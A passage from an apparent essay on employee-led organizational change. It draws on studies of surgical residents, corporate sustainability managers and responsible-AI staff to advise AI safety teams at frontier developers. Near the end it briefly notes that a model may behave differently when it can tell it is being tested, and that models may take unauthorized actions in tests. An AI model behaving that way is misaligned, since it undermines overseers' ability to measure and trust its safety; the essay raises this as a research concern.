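Short experiments also don't show how dissent affects later working relationships. Wu and colleagues' experiment took about 20 minutes, and the dissenters did not have to rely on the majority afterward for resources such as computing time. Lasting relationships might make dissent harder, because people can retaliate, or easier, because colleagues have learned whose judgment to trust.

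An AI developer could test some of this on its own staff. It could randomly choose which release reviews begin with everyone privately writing down their opinion, then compare the two types of review by how many serious problems reviewers find before launch and how many appear afterward. The staff would have real careers and shares at stake, and a company that releases models every few months might have useful results within a few years.

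## Field studies of change led by employees

Companies rarely run experiments on their own decisions. The next best evidence comes from similar organizations that attempted the same change, or from repeated attempts inside one organization. These studies include failures, which are mostly missing from Meyerson's interviews.

### Two hospitals and one rule

Surgical residents, the doctors training to be surgeons in American hospitals, used to work 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003 a rule limited them to 80, and a hospital that ignored it could lose its training program's accreditation. Even so, during the rule's first year, interns (the most junior residents) kept to the limit in only a third of general surgery programs.

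In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) compared Advent and Bayshore, her names for two teaching hospitals in the same region. She observed them for 15 months, beginning shortly before both started new programs to prepare for the rule. Each hospital had about 40 residents, had directors who supported the change, and added three residents to cover the nights.

Interns arrived at 4 a.m. and left at about 9 p.m. because they did all the routine work, such as the paperwork for new patients. To go home at 7 p.m., as the plan required, they had to hand unfinished work to night residents who were senior to them. Many surgeons and some trainees thought that a junior should never ask this of a senior, and that a good surgeon looks after a patient from beginning to end. Kellogg told MIT News she was surprised that many trainees didn't want shorter hours, since they were so exhausted that they often fell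 asleep while she observed them.

Before the programs began, interns did not hand over routine work in any of the shift changes Kellogg tracked. After each hospital settled into a pattern, interns at Advent handed it over 91 percent of the time, while those at Bayshore still never did.

The change succeeded at Advent and failed at Bayshore, even though support beforehand was more common at Bayshore. Of the residents above intern level whom Kellogg interviewed before the change, 11 of 17 at Bayshore favored it, compared with 12 of 28 at Advent.

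Opponents at both hospitals fought back. Staff surgeons spent less time teaching interns who tried to hand over work. Night residents pretended to forget the tasks they were given, and chief residents blamed the interns. Supporters complained about this to each other at lunch and in the hallways, which gave them the confidence to try again.

The hospitals differed in their afternoon meetings, where each surgical team reviewed its patients. Advent's teams met in private, and the chief resident, a senior resident, the intern and usually the night resident all came. Advent assigned residents to teams at random, so some teams had no opponents of the reform in some months. Bayshore's teams met in the residents' lounge, where people from other teams were using the computers, and usually only one senior person joined the intern. Advent's residents didn't treat their lounge as a place to work because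 it had a television and no computers, so the location of the computers may have partly determined whether the reform succeeded.

Kellogg calls a meeting like Advent's a relational space. It is held away from opponents, leaves time for conversation, and includes someone from every position whose work has to change. Having every position present let people solve practical problems. For example, an intern who no longer arrived at 4 a.m. had no time to write patient notes before surgery. The night resident offered to write them, and the chief agreed that on busy nights the intern could do them later in the day. When the same problem arose at Bayshore, the notes went unwritten and the intern blamed himself. Advent's supporters negotiated solutions to such problems in 55 percent of the 31 team meetings Kellogg analyzed. She saw no such negotiation in 149 informal gatherings of supporters at the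 two hospitals.

Advent's interns kept handing over work, opponents kept leaving it undone, and the staff surgeons complained that their operations were suffering. Supporters, who could now point to teams where handovers worked well, proposed replacing the most resistant night residents with an intern. The surgeons gave in ten and a half months after the program began. Bayshore's supporters made the same proposal, but they had stopped attempting handovers, so the surgeons there faced no such crisis and refused.

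Safety staff should be careful about copying this, because lapses in patient care were part of the pressure on the surgeons. A safety team can't responsibly let a safeguard fail to win an argument. But it could stop working weekends to finish tests on models that arrive late, so that executives see what the company's schedule requires.

Comparing two hospitals can't establish a single cause, and Kellogg acknowledged that differences in personality or in relationships with superiors might have mattered. Advent also had the more prestigious program. But its supporters tried the new way of working in afternoon meetings only when their team had no opponents, which is hard to explain if Advent's whole culture was more open to change. Bayshore's failure was also partial, as its interns' hours still fell from about 120 a week to about 100 because they spent fewer nights on call.

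### Health benefits for same-sex partners

In 1990 no major American corporation provided health insurance for the partners of gay and lesbian employees. By early 2004 more than 200 Fortune 500 companies did. In *Working It Out*, Raeburn (2004) found that most had adopted the benefits only after pressure from groups of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees. She surveyed 94 companies with and without such groups and interviewed 69 of the groups and ten executives. By 2006 the number of companies had reached 263, up from 28 ten years earlier (CNN Money, 2006).

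In 1994, two Ford employees, Alice McKeage and Rob Matras, risked their jobs by telling the company that they were gay and asking it to recognize them as it did other employee groups. A group for gay employees started the next year and later worked with outside organizations, including one in Chicago that let employees use its hotline and newsletter to recruit colleagues.

In *Effects of Movements and Opportunities on the Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health*, Chuang, Church and Hu tested how efforts inside and outside companies combined. Fortune 500 companies with a gay employee group adopted health benefits for same-sex partners at a higher rate. Having a group made less difference where the resources of local advocacy organizations were more concentrated, and when practical arguments in the press became more favorable. State laws had little influence on the adoption rate.

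Employee groups and outside pressure seem to have partly substituted for each other, though Chuang and colleagues had expected outside pressure to make the groups more effective. Either one could make managers less resistant. If the same is true of AI, safety staff will matter most at companies that face little pressure from regulators and customers. Friendlier companies may also have been more likely both to have employee groups and to grant the benefits, in which case the groups had less effect than it appears.

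Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford (2008), in *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, studied how domestic partner benefits spread through the Fortune 500. They argued that a company that adopted the benefits influenced other companies more if it was known for resisting activists than if it was known for giving in to them. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose long record of opposing communism made his 1972 visit to China hard to dismiss as softness. By this reasoning, a safeguard might spread faster among AI developers if the one with the least cautious reputation adopted it. Rivals can easily dismiss a safeguard that Anthropic adopts, because they expect Anthropic to be cautious.

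The concession was cheap, which probably helped a great deal. Companies reported that the benefits added less than 1 percent to their total benefits costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples*, and managers hoped to attract employees and customers. Delaying a model costs much more. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so a month's delay that lost it only 5 percent of a month's revenue would cost over $280 million.

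### How hospital managers won attention

Researchers use the term "issue selling" for the ways employees bring a matter to senior managers' attention and win support for it. A nurse who wants safer needles is selling an issue when she persuades her supervisor to put them on the agenda for the budget meeting.

Jane Dutton and colleagues (2001) asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe times when they had tried this, including times when they had failed. They collected 82 accounts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarizes the three types of move that the managers described:

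- Packaging is how a manager presents the issue. Managers made a business case for it or connected it to goals that the hospital already had.
- Involvement means bringing in colleagues and superiors, either formally or in private conversation.
- Process covers when and how to raise the issue. Managers used official channels, studied the subject before they spoke, and thought about when to persist.

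The managers also thought these moves required knowing the organization, such as who would care about an issue and what kind of argument people there respected. A new safety researcher may not know which vice president can delay a model's release, even if they understand its dangers better than anyone else in the company.

This study is weaker evidence than Kellogg's because it covers one hospital and relies on the managers' memories. People can easily convince themselves that their successes were well planned and their failures badly timed, so the study shows only what experienced managers believe works. Most of the issues they raised also concerned the hospital's performance, which gave senior managers a reason to welcome them.

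### Environmental staff at a fast-moving chip maker

The workplace most like an AI developer in these studies is a large computer chip manufacturer that Jennifer Howard-Grenville called Chipco. She worked there full time for nine months as a student intern. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007) describes how Chipco's environmental staff learned to sell their issues, and her conference paper *Getting In* gives more detail on individual projects.

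Chipco introduced a new manufacturing process about every two years. The roughly 1,500 engineers who developed these processes had great power in the company because faster chips depended on their work. The environmental group had three managers and eight engineers. Executives had begun to take environmental issues seriously after regulators banned or restricted some chemicals and after permits and local objections delayed new factories.

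The group's main difficulty was timing. It couldn't design a way to treat waste until the engineers had decided which chemicals to use, and by then the factory was almost due to open. In one early project, Destructor, a better method of treating a toxic liquid would have taken about a year and a half to develop, so the company chose the method that was ready. That method caused frequent factory shutdowns. AI safety staff face a similar problem when they can't test a model's dangerous abilities until training has produced them and when the company has already planned the launch.

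Howard-Grenville analyzed seven projects and recorded what people did to advance each one. She paid particular attention to framing, such as providing data, comparing the problem with a familiar one, and telling others what to expect. People also asserted their expertise, appealed to company commitments, and followed the engineers' decision procedures.

| Project | Goal | Started | Framing as a share of all moves | Participants' verdict |
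|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Destructor | Treat a toxic liquid waste | 1992 | 21% | Failure |
| Greenhouse | Use less of certain greenhouse gases | 1993 | 30% | Failure |
| Recycler | Recycle an acid | 1994 | 37% | Failure |
| Decision Tool | Improve environmental decisions | 1997 | 48% | Success |
| Clean Air | Cut hazardous air emissions | 1997 | 55% | Success |
| Blue Skies | Deal with a harmless but visible plume | 1997 | 67% | Success |
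| Capturer | Build equipment that Greenhouse needed | 1997 | 30% | Failure |

In Blue Skies, environmental staff changed how they framed a proposal to remove the plume. They first argued for it mainly because the neighbors disliked the plume. A manufacturing manager replied that the company would get better press by giving the $500,000 it would cost per plant to local schools. At the next meeting, the staff began with data showing that the factory's air-cleaning equipment was performing badly, and mentioned the neighbors on the second page. They also compared the plume with an earlier odor problem that had cost $11 million to solve. The company's environmental council then agreed on a recommendation.

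Clean Air was a more serious problem. The group showed how the emissions would limit the number of chips the factory could make, instead of reporting them in the usual units of pollution. It got a third of a process engineer's time, along with money from the engineers' budget, and the company had selected and demonstrated equipment within four months.

A senior manager approved Capturer, but that support was not enough. After the approval, the group concentrated on procedures and resources because it assumed that everyone saw the need. When the equipment ran into technical trouble, few people outside the group defended it. An AI safety team with the chief executive's approval could make the same mistake if it never explains why a test is needed to the engineers who have to run it.

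The percentages are less precise than they look, since Capturer's 30 percent is only about seven moves out of 23. The failed projects may also have been harder. Greenhouse and Capturer both faced serious engineering problems, while Decision Tool required no new equipment and the Blue Skies plume was harmless. Framing could therefore have accompanied success without causing much of it. Blue Skies is more persuasive evidence than the percentages because the same people made a similar request to the same council twice and got a better response the second time.

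Framing also had drawbacks. One manager worried that the Decision Tool oversimplified complex decisions. Another said that the group sometimes ended up solving "yesterday's problems." In 1998, six years after Chipco set up its first senior committee on the subject, an environmental manager said that most of the group's work was still "tack-on solutions."

### Conditions for success at AI developers

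Four conditions recur in these studies, though not every success had all of them.

Advent's supporters needed a protected space where they could work out the details without their opponents watching, and the gay employee groups gave people somewhere to organize. Safety staff at AI developers have part of this, because they have their own teams and meetings. But a meeting of safety researchers is more like the lunch tables Kellogg describes than Advent's afternoon meetings, since the people who train the model and schedule its launch aren't there. A better meeting would include one sympathetic person from each of those jobs. Safety staff can arrange that themselves, although secrecy between teams may make it difficult.

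Reform failed at Bayshore even though the directors supported it, which suggests that reformers need allies at several ranks. The staff surgeons, who ranked between the directors and the interns, had their own work to protect. AI developers are unusually promising places for reform because some of their most senior people share the fear of catastrophe, but they might have a similar problem in the middle ranks. For example, a product manager with a launch date might never argue against safety in principle but repeatedly need the computers for other work.

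Outside rules helped some of these employees. The 80-hour weekly limit on residents' work helped interns justify themselves to their seniors. One intern said that handing over work no longer felt like asking for a favor because "I'm just sticking by the rules." Still, the limit changed little at most hospitals until somebody inside insisted on it. Chipco's environmental staff also benefited from regulators, while the gay employee groups had support from advocacy organizations but little help from state law. The laws that build on AI developers' own safety policies give staff something to cite, but they are weaker than the 80-hour limit where the company can rewrite its policy.

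Safety staff can frame a danger in the organization's own terms whenever it would also hurt the product, much as Clean Air's emissions were a limit on production. This is harder when a model works well for customers but might one day act against them. Engineers who respect data will ask for a measurement of that risk, and there may be no good one. A team that chooses its projects by how well they can be framed in the organization's terms will neglect that risk.

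### How many attempts the successes took

In most of these cases, employees could try again after a failure. Chipco's environmental group had already failed at three projects when it started the ones that succeeded in 1997. Gay employees whose company refused them benefits one year could ask again the next, and Bayshore could have tried its reform again with new interns.

Even a very successful campaign can be slow at any one company. The number of Fortune 500 companies without partner benefits fell from 472 in 1996 to 237 in 2006, while the number offering them rose more than ninefold. If the list had contained the same companies throughout, about 7 percent of those still without the benefits would have adopted them each year. At that rate, a particular company would have had only about a 13 percent chance of adopting them within two years.

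AI developers release models much more often than Chipco changed its manufacturing process, so safety staff may get more attempts at change each year. Chipco's group took five years, or about two and a half generations of its process, to get from its first project to its first successes. If people learn mainly by going through releases, an AI safety team could gain the same experience in less than a year. But Howard-Grenville also attributes the group's progress to assets it built up gradually. If these include colleagues' trust, frequent releases may not speed up progress much, because trust depends partly on how long people have known each other.

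## Corporate sustainability managers

Chipco's environmental staff belonged to an occupation that has grown quickly since the 1990s. Many large companies now employ sustainability managers, whose job is to reduce the harm the business does to people and the environment. Companies often call this work corporate social responsibility, or CSR, a label that also covers areas such as labor rights and consumer safety. The most senior managers are called chief sustainability officers. The recruitment firm Weinreb Group counted 29 of them at publicly traded companies in 2011, 95 in 2021 and 183 in 2023 (Hatsios, 2023, *Chief Sustainability Officers*).

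Corporate sustainability management resembles AI safety work more closely than any other established occupation does. A company hires sustainability managers to pursue a goal that it says it has and that can cost it money. Unlike some tempered radicals, these managers don't have to hide their cause, but their employer decides how far they may pursue it.

### Activists in business clothes

*Hippies on the Third Floor* (Wright, Nyberg and Grant, 2012) draws on interviews with sustainability managers and consultants in Australia about their work on climate change. It describes three identities that the interviewees moved between: the green change agent, the rational manager and the committed activist. They coped with the contradictions by showing different identities in different settings. For example, a manager might tell the board how much money a new boiler would save, but tell friends that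 cutting emissions is too urgent to depend on whether it saves money.

Switching lets a manager keep her convictions while she does business, but her executives may never learn what she thinks. An AI safety researcher could have the same problem if she tells executives that a test will reassure customers but tells only her friends that the model might kill everyone. The executives could reasonably drop the test once customers stop asking for it.

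Carollo and Guerci (2018), in *'Activists-in-a-suit'*, asked how corporate sustainability managers see themselves. In 2014 they interviewed 26 managers in Italy, mostly members of one professional association, for one to two hours each. They avoided words such as "identity" and "tension" so as not to steer the answers. They found that the managers felt torn between business and values, between being insiders and outsiders, and between the short and long term.

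A manager at a big insurance company insisted she was no do-gooder and said her colleagues called her a hyena. Another had moved into sustainability after a serious illness, because her marketing job conflicted with her values. A third admitted he had given up some personal values, but he had chosen a big company because he thought he could "really make the difference here". Many safety researchers give the same reason for working at a frontier developer.

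Managers who put values first were a minority, and only a few tried to hold on to both sides of a tension, as Meyerson and Scully recommend. Companies may prefer to hire business-minded people for these jobs, or the jobs may make people business-minded, and one round of interviews can't show which. The same uncertainty applies to an AI safety team that agrees with its executives on most things.

### How they win over colleagues

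Wickert and de Bakker's *Pitching for Social Change* (2018) examines how corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers persuade colleagues who don't much care about the moral side of an issue. According to IÉSEG's *How to “sell” CSR in large companies*, the study began with 54 interviews at German multinationals in 2012 and 2013, and another 45 followed. Most of the managers were in middle management and had little formal power. One described the CSR department as "an internal NGO". They took care to blend in, and one joked about wearing a suit instead of "hippie boots". They aimed for a steady series of small wins.

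The sustainability managers reported that many chief executives already regarded CSR as a "must have", but most middle managers did not. When asked to change their daily work, middle managers typically answered that the new tasks didn't fit their financial goals. The staff surgeons who blocked reform at Bayshore were in a similar position.

Wickert and de Bakker (2019), in *How CSR Managers Can Inspire Other Leaders to Act on Sustainability*, describe four tactics that the managers found most effective:

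- They built a network of sympathetic colleagues and used it to start pilot projects.
- They connected sustainability to particular jobs. Factory workers handled hazardous materials more carefully when managers talked about protecting themselves and their co-workers, and company goals worked less well.
- They matched the argument to the listener. People with a background in finance wanted numbers, marketing staff cared about reputation, and shop-floor workers responded better to the argument that it was the right thing to do.
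- They made comparisons. One manager set up a competition among factories for the most sustainable production, and others showed marketing or personnel staff how the company ranked against its rivals.

These are the managers' own views of what worked. A colleague who agreed to recycle more might have been responding to a new law or a superior's order without the managers knowing. The tactics are plausible, but the interviews are weak evidence that they work, about as weak as Dutton's hospital accounts.

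de Roo, Wickert and colleagues (2025), in *From seller to broker*, extended this work to managers who use outside stakeholders to win support inside. A safety researcher might likewise bring a worried customer to a meeting, if the company's secrecy rules allow it.

### The business-case dilemma

A business case is an argument that a responsible action will also make the company money. Sustainability managers need one to persuade most of the people who control budgets. One of the Italian managers said her biggest aspiration was "to find the business case". But a manager who relies on this argument can only win support for profitable actions, and will lose that support if they stop being profitable.

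Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It can cut 20,000 tonnes with measures that pay for themselves, such as insulation, and another 30,000 at a cost of $40 a tonne. A manager who argues only from profit will win only the first 20,000 tonnes of cuts. If the government then charges $50 for every tonne emitted, the other 30,000 become profitable too, because the company spends $1.2 million to save $1.5 million. If a later government abolishes the charge, those measures lose $1.2 million a year and, by the manager's own argument, the company should end them, even though each tonne does as much harm as before.

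She could make the moral argument at that point, but her colleagues may no longer think of her subject in moral terms. *Vocabularies of Motive for Corporate Social Responsibility*, a history of the debate in Germany from 1970 to 2014, describes how moral motives for CSR became increasingly marginal as business, the state and civil society groups came to agree on the business case. Meyerson and Scully worried that a tempered radical who speaks her managers' language will lose her own, and in Germany much of the field seems to have moved away from moral language together.

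The dilemma is hard to solve because a manager who refuses to talk about money may get nothing. A partial remedy is to give both the financial and the non-financial reasons for a measure and write both down. If the company later finds that the measure no longer pays, it will still have a record that profit was never the only reason for it.

### How climate commitments became ordinary business

Wright and Nyberg's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) followed five large corporations in Australia from 2005 to 2015, in banking, insurance, energy, manufacturing and media. All five had publicly promoted their work on climate change. Wright and Nyberg found a common three-stage pattern.

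In the framing stage, senior executives presented climate change as a strategic business issue. They talked about innovation and opportunity, and avoided suggesting that anyone might have to make sacrifices. In the localizing stage, managers turned this into practical projects, such as saving energy and selling "green" products, and measured the benefits to the company. In the normalizing stage, the companies cut back their climate work or absorbed it into broader programs with vaguer aims, and market concerns took priority again. New chief executives sometimes planned to go "back to basics".

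A sustainability manager could spend years on projects that succeeded by the company's measures while the original ambition disappeared, even though nobody had openly abandoned it. At an AI developer, a similar shift might begin with a promise to make the arrival of superintelligence safe. Staff would then build safeguards that business customers like, and after some years "safety" might mean mainly that the product is reliable.

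Wright and Nyberg concluded that criticism drove the process. Critics kept exposing the conflict between protecting the climate and making a profit, and the companies responded by tying their climate work more closely to the business. This finding is uncomfortable for people who hope to improve AI developers by pointing out their inconsistencies, because a company whose conduct doesn't match its promise can remove the inconsistency by weakening the promise.

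Five cases without a comparison group can't show how often commitments weaken in this way. The companies had also made unusually prominent promises, so they had more to retreat from. During the study, Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014. Some of the retreat may therefore have come from the loss of outside pressure rather than from how corporations absorb a cause.

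*We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (Wright and Nyberg, LSE Business Review, 2018) calls for mandatory regulation of fossil fuel extraction and use. The study supports their distrust of voluntary commitments more directly than it supports regulation, since the Australian government showed that regulation can also be reversed.

### Losing influence by succeeding

A manager can also lose influence because the company has accepted her ideas. *Reconsidering the ‘Symmetry’ Between Institutionalization and Professionalization* (Risi and Wickert, 2017) draws on 85 interviews, 67 of them with CSR managers, at German and Swiss multinationals between 2012 and 2014. More than a third of the managers had no budget of their own and teams of one to three people. About 10 percent reported directly to the chief executive, the chairman or the board.

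Early on, a company needs someone who knows what corporate social responsibility (CSR) involves and can get other departments started, so the CSR manager goes to strategy meetings and gains staff. Her job is to teach the purchasing department to check its suppliers and the accountants to track emissions. One manager told the researchers, "Our mission is fulfilled if we are no longer needed." Once the departments can do this work without her, the company has less reason to invite her to strategy meetings.

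At a utility, the CSR department's budget began to shrink after 2012 and its staff fell from nine to six, while the company's formal CSR practices became more advanced. Another company closed its department because it thought other units could do most of the work more efficiently. A third halved its department and moved data to operations staff, awareness campaigns to the personnel department, and responsible investment to financial analysts. The manager there thought CSR itself was "not suffering at all".

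Some managers kept their influence by finding new problems to work on. At a consumer goods and retail company, two corporate social responsibility (CSR) employees moved to marketing during company-wide budget cuts. Their manager won two new posts by taking on hazardous chemicals in textiles and data privacy, and he still reported to the chief executive. An engineering company raised its CSR budget by 10 percent after its managers took up issues such as carbon emissions and the supply chain.

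It is hard to tell how common the decline was, because Risi and Wickert chose people for the final round of 24 interviews whose earlier answers suggested that their role was changing and their influence might be shrinking. They sensibly asked for figures on staff and budgets, since people may hide a loss of status. But the figures show only that a department shrank, not why, and a manager who has lost her budget has an obvious reason to say that her work is done.

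Risi and Wickert also judged how established CSR was by practices such as reporting and auditing. A company can have all of these and still pollute as much as before, which would be decoupling. When a department shrinks, the important question is whether the people who inherited its work will accept a cost that the sustainability manager would have asked them to bear. A purchasing manager with a savings target, for example, may check every supplier and still buy from the cheapest.

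### Whether the posts reduce pollution

The best evidence that these posts can change what a company does comes from American factories' records of toxic releases from 2000 to 2020. Using these records, *An Empirical Evaluation* found that appointing a chief sustainability officer can reduce releases by 20 percent. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. If releases fell by 30 percent at companies that appointed an officer and by 10 percent at similar companies that didn't, the difference would suggest an effect of about 20 percentage points.

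A reduction that large would matter a great deal to people living near a factory. However, a company may appoint an officer because it has already decided to clean up, and that decision could then explain the reduction. The result is also about toxic chemicals, so it doesn't show that the posts reduce carbon emissions.

Other results are mixed. A study of more than 400 large American companies, which one of its authors summarized for INSEAD Knowledge, found that those with a chief sustainability officer did more responsible things and fewer irresponsible ones. But *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* concluded that creating the post may be more symbolic than substantive. Among companies already performing poorly, it found no association between appointing an officer and later performance. In highly polluting industries, companies with such an officer have tended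 to pollute more, though the officers seemed to help where regulation was strict. Heavy polluters may have more reason to appoint one.

Companies with a sustainability officer in top management tend to disclose more about climate change. Disclosure is useful to outsiders, but it is much cheaper than cutting emissions and could improve without any cut. Similarly, *CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance* (Meqbel, 2025) suggests that having a board committee on social responsibility might not guarantee a company's commitment, so it examines features such as the committee's size, independence and meeting frequency.

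These results suggest that the posts help most where a company already performs fairly well or faces legal pressure to improve. If safety teams work the same way, they will do the least good at the most reckless AI developers. This conclusion is tentative because the studies measure different things and companies choose whether to create the post.

The Weinreb Group's count ends in 2023, before companies retreated from climate commitments in 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how many posts survived. BP, for instance, announced in February 2025 that it would spend more on oil and gas and less on low-carbon energy than it had planned. Even a newer count would be hard to interpret, because a company can keep the title but take away the budget, or close the department because other people now do the work. To tell a retreat from a success, an observer would have to check whether anyone still does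 the work when it costs money.

### What safety staff have in common with them

Sustainability managers and safety staff can both quote their employer's stated goals, which gets them a hearing and makes it awkward for a colleague to oppose them openly. But these goals settle little about what the company must do. At the Australian companies, executives could keep saying they cared about the climate while changing what that required. A safety team should therefore look for commitments that specify an action and a date, and notice when the company replaces one with a general aim.

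Sustainability managers and AI safety staff usually don't make the final decision. A sustainability manager can tell the purchasing department that a supplier is dangerous, but somebody else signs the contract. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group likewise only recommends safeguards. The German managers coped by building relationships across the company, which took time. Safety staff have less time before each release, so they need to build those relationships before they find a problem.

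Sustainability managers and AI safety staff both depend on the business case for their work. That case may currently be stronger at AI developers, because many of the failures that worry safety staff also make a model a worse product. Safety staff will probably have the most trouble winning support for measures that protect people who aren't customers, or that prevent harms so severe that the company would no longer exist to pay for them.

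A company can also use sustainability managers or AI safety staff to improve its reputation, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". This gives the staff some leverage, because a company that has advertised a team will be embarrassed if the team resigns. They have more leverage over decisions the public would understand than over technical shortcuts that nobody outside the company would notice.

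### Where the analogy breaks down

Safety staff have scarcer skills than CSR managers. Risi and Wickert contrast CSR managers, who give their knowledge away, with professions such as law, whose members keep control over how others apply theirs. An engineer can't learn to look for deception in a model as quickly as a buyer can learn to use a supplier checklist. This helps safety staff, since they are harder to replace and other employers want them. However, many of them could also work on making models more capable, and a company may try to move them to that work. Safety staff may also be tempted to stay indispensable by not teaching engineers their skills, which would protect the team's influence at the expense of safety.

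Many safety researchers also work on the product itself. An alignment researcher may help to train the model, whereas a sustainability manager at a cement company doesn't usually run the kiln. The researcher can sometimes make the model safer without first persuading another department. But her work can do harm if her methods also speed up the development of the next dangerous model, which few sustainability managers have to worry about.

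Each large advance in AI also brings new problems for a safety team to work on, whereas the CSR managers who stayed influential had to look for new subjects, such as data privacy. A safety team is therefore less likely to become unnecessary because everyone has learned its methods. Executives might still suspect the team of exaggerating each new danger to protect its budget, so it helps if the team also says when an old danger has turned out to be small.

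The chief executive of an AI developer may already share the safety staff's belief that AI could destroy humanity. Staff then do not have to prove that the problem exists, and they may get money and access. But they lose one of their best hopes, that explaining the danger would change his decisions, because he already accepts the danger and has decided to build AI anyway. Instead, they have to change his mind about what competitors will do or how well the safeguards work.

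An executive who shares the change agents' beliefs can also leave, and the successor may not share them. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, so the company is less likely than most public companies to get a new chief executive with a "back to basics" plan. This protection lasts only as long as the founders keep their current priorities.

The last difference is a serious disadvantage for safety staff, because nobody has a unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon for the risk that a model will someday seize power or help someone make a weapon. A tonne is only a proxy for the damage carbon does, but it lets a sustainability manager set a target, compare factories and show that a project worked. Measurement also lets outsiders check on her, and the American study of toxic releases was possible because factories had records of them.

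Safety staff can count narrower things, such as how often a model takes unauthorized actions in a test. These counts are useful, but a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring carbon dioxide. A safety team may therefore be unable to prove its worth when the company is cutting budgets. A team that has achieved nothing is also harder to identify, so a developer could keep one for years, believing that it was working.

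## Interviews and surveys of responsible-AI and integrity staff

Large technology companies employed people to do work similar to AI safety years before most of the public had heard of it. Responsible-AI (or AI ethics) staff look for harms such as a hiring program that rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Integrity staff, mainly at social media companies, try to limit false information, harassment and manipulation. Most of the interviews below took place between 2018 and 2022, so they describe the industry before ChatGPT and the race that followed.

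These employees worked in a less established profession than sustainability managers, but their working conditions were closer to those at AI developers. Their companies' software changed constantly, and they had to persuade engineers and product managers who had launch dates to meet.

### Why companies created the jobs

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Much of that pressure followed scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

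The companies hired these people in response to criticism of how they did business, but expected them to work in ways that suited the business. Metcalf and colleagues describe three beliefs that shaped the job. The first was that talented people can handle any problem, so companies trusted engineers to judge the ethics of their own products. The second was that every problem has a technical solution, so companies turned ethics into checklists and software for measuring bias. The third was that the market sets the limits of what is possible. A senior research leader said that people would ignore an ethics process they saw as a roadblock "because they don't have to".

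A completed checklist can give the impression that nobody needs to think about ethics any more, and safety testing carries the same risk. Metcalf and colleagues point out that NASA knew clearly which losses were intolerable, such as the death of a crew, while technology companies had no formal limit on the damage they could cause. Unlike those companies, frontier AI developers try to set such limits in their safety policies, although they can also change those limits.

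### Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies. The paper calls these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for their work themselves. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study probably missed those who worked under the strictest secrecy.

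The ethics workers found most colleagues agreeable, but this often made little difference once a launch was near. Product managers controlled the time and the money. Teams often asked for an ethics review after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious change would delay the release. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage. Some product managers may not have known whom to ask. When Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies, six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

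Companies also judged employees by metrics that ethics work rarely improved, such as revenue or monthly users. A doctoral student whom the study calls James spent an internship looking for evidence that a platform's harms would cost the company more than slowing the platform down. He never saw convincing enough evidence, and without it the company carried on as before.

That standard of proof would be even harder to meet for a catastrophe. Suppose a month's delay would cost an AI developer $300 million, and an accident would destroy the company, worth $1 trillion. The delay would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the accident by more than 0.03 percentage points. No safety team could measure a difference that small, so a company that demanded the evidence James had to look for would never delay.

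Better metrics are only a partial answer. One ethics worker thought it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main measures of success. But some practitioners in another interview study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than missing ones. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) argues that basing the authority of ethics work on numbers takes authority away from people who describe harm from their own experience.

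Reorganizations caused other problems. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Permanent staff had little to work with besides relationships they had spent years building, and a reorganization could also end those relationships.

### Depending on persuasion

Most of the ethics workers couldn't require a team to do anything. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, asked around to find out who had influence on a team, then made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. A third worried about how often she could message an engineer before becoming a nuisance.

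These methods sometimes worked, depending on who was involved. Ethics workers put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. This was a sensible use of their time, but it could leave the least careful teams with the least attention.

The workers also took on personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to be the one who would find a serious problem just before a launch. He would have had to tell people senior to him to stop, with no protection if they got angry. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalized backgrounds faced more of this pressure, partly because they felt more obliged to speak up.

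### What helped

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven volunteered their time on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Their organizations mostly acted when bad publicity or a regulator forced them to. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem.

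A few organizations had gone further and had review boards, a way to take a problem to senior managers, and rules that made particular teams responsible for fixing it. A minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed also described mandatory assessments at the start of a project, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Those who had such a process usually liked it. It at least meant that a review no longer depended on finding a sympathetic engineer.

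Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups independently recommended a power to veto an AI system. They wanted people at many levels to have it, from employees to outside board members, and thought its most important feature was that nobody could overrule it. The participants were self-selected, and the workshop did not show that vetoes work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have a veto that nobody can overrule, but the foundation's safety committee does.

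*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a later study of AI ethics professionals, is more encouraging about what they can do without a veto. It reports that they sometimes had enough power to introduce new practices that changed products. It also warns against relying on them without robust regulation.

### What engineers did with their concerns

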